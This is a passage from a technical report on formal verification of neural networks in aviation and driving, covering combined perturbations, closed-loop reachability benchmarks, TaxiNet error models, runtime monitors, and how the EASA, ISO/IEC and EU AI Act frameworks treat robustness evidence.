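Defenders of local robustness can answer that these networks met a badly chosen specification. Mangal and colleagues accept that a network should change its answer when an image's meaning changes, and their separation assumption excludes such cases. They also cite evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust. A robustness proof is therefore some evidence that the answer is correct on ordinary inputs, but the Shadow Attack shows that it is poor evidence when someone has chosen the input to deceive the network.

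### Conditions that combine

Fog, glare and a dirty lens can occur together, and proving a model robust to each one separately does not prove it robust to all three at once. In the Airbus results, for example, the verifier proved 235 images robust to noise of up to 0.05, but only 194 of those when brightness could also change by up to 0.1. Only 24 images failed under the brightness change alone, so at least 17 passed both separate checks but lacked a proof for the combination.

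Ten conditions can occur in 1,023 combinations, and each condition also varies in strength. If a verifier split each range of strengths into 16 slices, as Ghalan and colleagues did for fog, it would have to check 4,096 cases for three simultaneous conditions and about a million for five. It would have to repeat these checks at every camera position.

The number of tests on a grid grows just as fast, and the tests leave gaps between the grid points, so proof still compares favourably. A verifier may also reach a result for a large region without splitting it. Developers can shrink the problem by excluding combinations of conditions from the operational design domain, for example by forbidding operation in fog when the sun is low. The system then needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the domain.

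### Conditions without a formula

Ghalan and colleagues had to leave rain out of their driving study. Their blends need one fixed degraded image at each position, but the simulator draws rain partly at random from moment to moment. They also considered a public dataset that pairs real photographs in bad weather with clear views of the same places. But the two photographs in each pair come from separate drives, so they differ in viewpoint and objects as well as weather.

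Unfamiliar objects are even harder to specify. An engineer can paste a known truck into a taxiway image, but nobody can list every object that might fall onto a taxiway. Mangal and colleagues argue that no formal specification can capture the general idea of two images having the same meaning. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues defend pixel balls partly because people can at least define them, and note that the same techniques extend to rotations and other changes with known formulas.

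For tabular models, a new patient population can change the correct answer without changing the inputs. Suppose a children's hospital adopts a model built to predict risk from adults' blood tests. The same blood count can be normal at one age and alarming at another, so if the table has no age column, the same row can require a different prediction for a child than for an adult. Extending the proof to more inputs does not help, because it already covers these rows. Only data on what happened to the new patients can expose the error.

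### From one answer to a moving system

In a closed loop, each output changes the next input. A steering error may disappear at the next frame, or it may move the car to a position where the network performs worse. Verifying the loop means computing every state the vehicle can reach and checking that none is dangerous.

The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds. It bounds the network's commands over that set, uses the equations of motion to enclose the states that can follow, and repeats the calculation for each control step. The difficulty is that errors in the bounds can feed on themselves. Take a vehicle x metres from the centre line and a network that always steers back by half the distance, so that the next offset is

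x + u, with u = −0.5x.

If x starts between −1 and 1, the vehicle is within half a metre of zero after one step and within a millimetre after ten. A verifier that bounds x and u separately computes bounds of ±1.5 metres after one step and about ±58 metres after ten. Practical tools track how the command depends on the state, much as CROWN does inside a network, but smaller errors still build up.

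The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly competition that tests these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks' controllers have at most about 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and they receive the machine's state directly instead of camera images. The table shows five of the benchmarks, with a dash where the report gives no result for a tool.

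| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Swing a pendulum into a safe range | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4.1 s |
| Hold a small drone at its target height | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | undecided |
| Balance a pole on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set | undecided | – | – |
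| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | undecided | – | – | undecided |

The pendulum results differ because the tools model the controller's timing differently. Three tools model a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, while immrax models one that responds continuously. The same network passes under one timing assumption and fails under the other, so a proof about the control loop depends on a correct model of the electronics as well as the network.

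A proof about a network's individual advice also does not cover how pilots respond to that advice. One benchmark is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoid a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

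The cart needs a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 over the specification's ten seconds, so errors can build up. In the docking task, simulations look stable, but CORA's computed set of states grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. Apart from faster runtimes for JuliaReach, the results barely changed from 2025.

### Replacing the camera with a model

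To apply this method to a camera-based system, a verifier needs a description of how each state produces an image. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) distinguish three approaches. Engineers can model the camera and verify the network that processes its images. They can set a limit on perception error strict enough to keep the system safe, but this does not measure the risk when the network exceeds the limit. Or they can represent the camera and network together as a table of error probabilities.

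Geng, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, take the first approach. They train a network to generate the camera image from the vehicle's physical state alone. With this network in place of the camera, they can compute reachable states for the whole loop. On a simulated braking system and three standard control tasks, their robustness intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from an earlier kind of image generator. But the model produces exactly one image for each state, so the same position looks the same in fog and sunshine unless the engineer adds the weather to the state.

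Error probabilities work for networks of any size. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the taxiway's centre line. They ran it on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one range of angles with another:

| True class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
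|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the true class is 0, the estimate is right with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5 per cent. These probabilities, together with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

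The chain samples TaxiNet's error independently at each step. Five errors in a row therefore have a probability under 3 per cent in class 2, where TaxiNet is wrong 48 per cent of the time. If one long shadow causes all five errors, the probability could be close to 48 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mixture of images stays fixed over time.

Watson and colleagues relax the second assumption by building a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones, so a pooled table would describe neither well. Their method calculates the risk for a given sequence of conditions, such as 30 steps in bright light followed by 20 in the dark. It can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order or length of the sequence in advance. Each condition, including each combination such as darkness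 with rain, still needs its own labelled images.

### Does the model still fit?

The interval method of Peper and colleagues checks whether such a table still describes the system in a new place. It gives a nested guarantee, such as 70 per cent confidence that the system succeeds in at least 58 per cent of runs.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Confidence that the model still fitted was between 65 and 78 per cent for four datasets from the original environment, and 0 per cent for all ten datasets with a constant error added to the estimates. Peper and colleagues call this perfect discrimination, but the smallest error they added was 2.45 units in an area 12 units wide, and at that size the vehicle already missed the waypoint in half its runs. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether the model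 covered them, although an engineer would most want a warning about those.

The safety bounds were also loose. The vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each unchanged dataset, which alone supports a success rate above 99 per cent, but the guarantee from the model was only 58 per cent. For the simulated car that climbs a hill, the guarantee was 99.9 per cent, but in both starting states reported for it, the car was near the top and moving at or near its maximum speed. The overall confidence figure is a median over all states, so it can be high even if the model fits badly in a few dangerous ones.

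### Monitors during operation

A monitor checks each input while the model is in use and warns when a proof or test result may not apply. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which combinations of active neurons occur during training and warns when a new one appears. The warnings are always right that a combination is new, but a new combination may be harmless, and a dangerous image may trigger no warning because it produces a combination already recorded.

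*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how to combine a runtime monitor with a proof. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each unit in one hidden layer. A verifier then proves the specification for the later layers over the box defined by these ranges. In service, the monitor checks whether each image's values at that layer stay inside the box. The guarantee holds for every image that passes, so engineers don't need a formula for fog or rain.

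This method is limited to a weaker kind of specification. The box contains the hidden values of all the training images, so it can support a rule such as "never steer more than 30 degrees" but not "answer 'person' whenever a person is present". To avoid false alarms, some versions accept images that put a few units outside their ranges, but the original proof does not cover those images.

False alarms are the main practical drawback of runtime monitors. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) tested monitors on images from a vehicle on a track. The best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62 per cent of images taken in normal conditions. A version that also accepts small variations of the training images cut this to 0.125 per cent and detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often. At 30 frames per second, that is still one false alarm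 every 27 seconds on average. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings.

A robustness check can also serve as a monitor if the system withholds its answer whenever the check fails. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent classifies 83.54 per cent of images correctly, so this rule would discard correct answers on 17.5 per cent of all images. A check fast enough for a vehicle would probably reject more.

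For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked images against rules extracted from the network, and 82.1 per cent passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops or alerts an operator. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur 0.6 per cent of the time. But bad light could make every image fail, in which case the aircraft needs a safe way to continue without the network.

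### Is the specification or the solver the bottleneck?

Ghalan and colleagues say that formal methods for driving are limited by how disturbances are described, not by the mathematics. Alberti and colleagues say that the whole field still centres on local robustness and urgently needs languages for richer requirements. On this view, a faster verifier would only prove more results about small pixel changes.

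The evidence supports the critics where the input set has few unknowns. The verifier settled every brightness query at limits of 0.1 and 0.5 in the main Airbus results, and three tools settled every ACAS Xu query. The remaining question is whether those sets and properties are the right ones. But the solver is still a bottleneck for pixel noise, with almost half the Airbus images undecided at a radius of 0.05. The closed-loop tools also cannot yet verify the docking controller, even though its specification is clear.

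Defenders of formal verification point to the limits of testing. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing a lower rate at 5 per cent significance would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving, or about 76 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 100 kilometres per hour. A change to the software could invalidate the result.

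This is a strong argument against relying on test mileage alone, but a proof does not provide the missing accident rate. A theorem about steering in fog does not cover worn brakes or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Mangal and colleagues claim more modestly that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement in security-critical uses, and that a proof ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. The case for proof is strongest where an attacker may control the input, or where an engineer can state a requirement over a whole region of physical quantities, as in collision avoidance. It is weaker for a single brightness offset, which testing covers almost as well as proof does.

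## How do standards and regulators use this evidence?

Before a classifier that helps an aircraft taxi can enter service, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that the aircraft is safe to operate with it. A verifier's report can support part of that safety case, and several standards and guidance documents describe how. Most of them are voluntary or still in draft.

### A standard for formal methods on neural networks

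The most specific document is *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the 24029 series from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under this voluntary standard, developers describe both the network and the robustness requirement mathematically, then apply a formal method, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

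The developer must first define the network's domain through clear attributes. One example in the standard is a face detector that needs faces to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70 per cent visible. For the taxiing classifier, the attributes could include light level, visibility and distance to the object. The attributes should also have limits, so "haze" alone would not be enough.

The standard covers four kinds of property:

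| Property | What the assessor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | whether the output stays the same over a domain | a person is still classified as a person in dimmer light |
| Sensitivity | how far the output moves | an estimate of remaining life shifts by at most ten hours |
| Relevance | which inputs influence the output most | the wheels matter most in recognizing a vehicle |
| Reachability | which states a system can get into over many steps | an aircraft never reaches a collision |

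Local robustness is a form of stability, and the closed-loop competition tests reachability. Relevance depends more on human judgement than stability or reachability does. A program can rank the pixels by influence, but experts may disagree about whether the ranking is acceptable. ISO/IEC suggest they could settle such disputes by a vote.

A stability claim must state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected stability. A fair comparison between two networks also requires the same task, domain and objective. For example, if a manufacturer proves that its classifier is stable under brightness changes of up to 0.1, and a rival proves stability under noise of up to 0.05, the manufacturer could not use those results to call its classifier more robust.

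The clauses on stability and sensitivity set no thresholds, so the developer chooses them. Boeing's proofs at a perturbation radius of 0.0001 could satisfy the stability clause, even though a change that small cannot alter any pixel's grey level. An assessor still has to judge whether the radius is relevant to the camera.

Tree ensembles are outside the standard's scope. It covers ReLU and other piecewise linear networks, binarized networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The developer of a reactor alarm that uses gradient-boosted trees could borrow its definitions of domain, stability and sensitivity, but could not claim that the alarm conforms to a standard for neural networks.

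### The rest of the series

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

The ISO/IEC draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) would cover some of what proofs leave out. Developers would have to test disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations, such as fog with low sun. They would have to justify thresholds in advance and apply the relevant one to each part of the domain, so that good results by day could not hide poor results at dusk.

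If a developer moves a network to hardware that uses fewer digits or adds numbers in a different order, the draft also requires the assessment to account for those differences. Once the network is in service, the operator has to collect representative data regularly and check it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Any of these rules could change before publication.

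### What EASA expects

EASA's requirements for developing trained models, called "learning assurance", are part of a wider set called AI assurance. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It lists robustness testing as part of this evidence, along with data quality, monitoring and control over system versions. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the developer verified the model's robustness and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

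The effort spent gathering evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. EASA's Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, Level 2 covers systems that act under human oversight, and Level 3 covers systems that may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A classifier that highlights a person on the pilot's screen would be at Level 1. If it could brake the aircraft by itself, it would be at Level 2 or 3.

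The technical guidance is in EASA's Concept Paper, which does not bind applicants. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August.

EASA is also turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, containing what it calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for individual aviation domains. EASA's conference paper, prepared for September 2026, lists only the first notice and still describes it as a proposal.

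This guidance does not specify which verifier a developer should use or how many images the proofs should cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting objectives such as those for the operational design domain.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation industry standards, have worked on a joint standard for developing machine-learned systems, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications and left broader standards for later. A manufacturer could propose a proof to the FAA as evidence for one project before any general rule exists, but the FAA's agreement would not automatically extend to the next project.

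### The ForMuLA report

EASA and the aerospace company Collins examined the role of proofs in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended, for a set of key certification objectives. The team demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. It combined formal methods with statistical techniques, and also used them to assess data quality.

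The report recommends no particular method or tool and concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs. Cofer (2023), in slides from Collins, goes further, describing formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance" for these objectives, validated by EASA. An applicant could cite the report as a reason for EASA to consider a proof, but would still have to justify the specification and the tool for its own model.

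The bearing network is also a favourable example. Like the Collins networks in the verification competition, it takes sensor readings, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of readings. Airlines would use its output for maintenance on the ground, where a person has time to question a strange estimate. A camera network that controls a moving aircraft has far more inputs and leaves much less time to correct an error.

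EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). It had launched MLEAP in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA lists three test cases for the project: transcribing air-traffic radio, avoiding collisions between drones with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft from images during maintenance. EASA plans to use the results in its rulemaking and its work with EUROCAE.

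These projects are research, not product approvals, and Airbus does not plan to use the taxiing prototype that Elboher and colleagues checked. Manufacturers seldom publish the full evidence behind an approval, so the public case studies do not show whether any approved product has relied on a proof about a neural network.

### Does the verifier need approval too?

If engineers rely on a program to find faults, a fault in it can let a dangerous product through. Aviation authorities deal with this through tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its task. EASA's conference paper says an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

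DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, applies a similar principle to conventional, non-AI tools such as the verifier Marabou. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, also requires the applicant to justify that a method is sound. That justification would not have revealed the average-pooling error behind several false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, because the method was sound and the error was in the code.

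A developer could reduce the work of qualifying a verifier by having it produce a proof that a small, separate program can check. The developer would then have to qualify the checker, but might not need to qualify the much larger verifier. Where no checkable proof is available, benchmarks with planted counterexamples could supply some of the evidence that the verifier is reliable. If the verifier reports a counterexample, the developer needs neither a proof nor a benchmark, because running the model on that input can confirm it.

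### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A counterexample can reveal an unknown hazardous scenario, and the developer can then fix the system or exclude that scenario from the operational design domain. A proof covers only the scenarios described in its specification, so it does not reveal new ones.

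ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses safety risks from AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish before it has the level of agreement a full standard needs. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

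In a safety case, a proof would be evidence for a claim about one component, and the rest of the argument has to connect that claim to the vehicle. The highway steering proofs by Ghalan and colleagues, for example, bound only an average error, so a developer would need separate evidence that the car stays in its lane.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only document here that is already binding law. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and where appropriate the provider must guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no perturbation radius and does not require a formal proof, so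 a provider could meet it with test results alone.

The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024, but an amending regulation has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies indirectly to aircraft and road vehicles. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

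Harmonised standards will matter more to most providers than the wording of the article. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has listed for the Act in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing standards for the Act and has also worked with ISO and IEC on Part 2 of the 24029 series. In December 2023 the European bodies adopted Part 1 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), but Part 1 surveys methods and sets no requirements for providers to meet. A proof that follows Part 2 can serve as evidence of robustness, but an ISO standard creates no legal presumption unless the EU lists a European version of it.

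### A safety argument for the taxiing classifier

Suppose a developer wants to use a successor to the Airbus prototype to warn pilots about people on the taxiway. The developer's main claim might be that in daylight, with visibility above 800 metres, the classifier labels a person as "negative" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The developer takes one image per encounter, from the last moment when the aircraft can still brake in time, so that frames from the same video don't count as separate tests.

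Testing has to establish the failure rate. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence requires 2,995 independent encounters without a missed person. Airbus recorded its images on 400 flights. Even if every flight had supplied one independent encounter and the classifier had classified them all correctly, the result would support only a rate below about 1 in 134 at the same confidence.

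A proof can then extend each test to other lighting. For every image of a person, the verifier checks that the "person" score stays above the "negative" score under any brightness offset up to 0.1. If it proves all 2,995 cases, the claim also covers new encounters under offsets of that size.

In the published results for the prototype, 24 of 1,097 images had a counterexample at this brightness limit. The developer would have to find out which counterexamples caused the network to classify a person as "negative", then retrain the network or narrow the operational design domain. After retraining, they would have to repeat the proofs and the test, preferably on newly drawn encounters.

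Formal proof would contribute much less for noise, because the verifier could neither prove nor disprove robustness on many of the prototype's images. The developer could instead measure the camera's real noise, add similar random noise to the test images, and estimate how often the model's output changes. This would be reasonable evidence of robustness to ordinary sensor noise, but weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker, who could choose the noise pattern.

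Several assumptions would still need evidence of their own:

- The brightness formula matches real changes in daylight, which the developer could check by photographing the same scenes at different times.
- The earlier detection stage finds the person and centres the image correctly.
- The aircraft runs the verified network and shrinks its images in the same way.
- The test encounters resemble those at the airports where the aircraft will operate.

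A monitor could measure light and visibility and warn the pilots when conditions leave the declared domain. It could not confirm that a new image is within the proved brightness range, because that range is defined relative to a recorded image and the monitor has no earlier image of the same encounter to compare. At Level 1 the pilots would still be watching the taxiway, so the developer would also have to show that the pilots notice the warning and do not start relying on the classifier when it is off.
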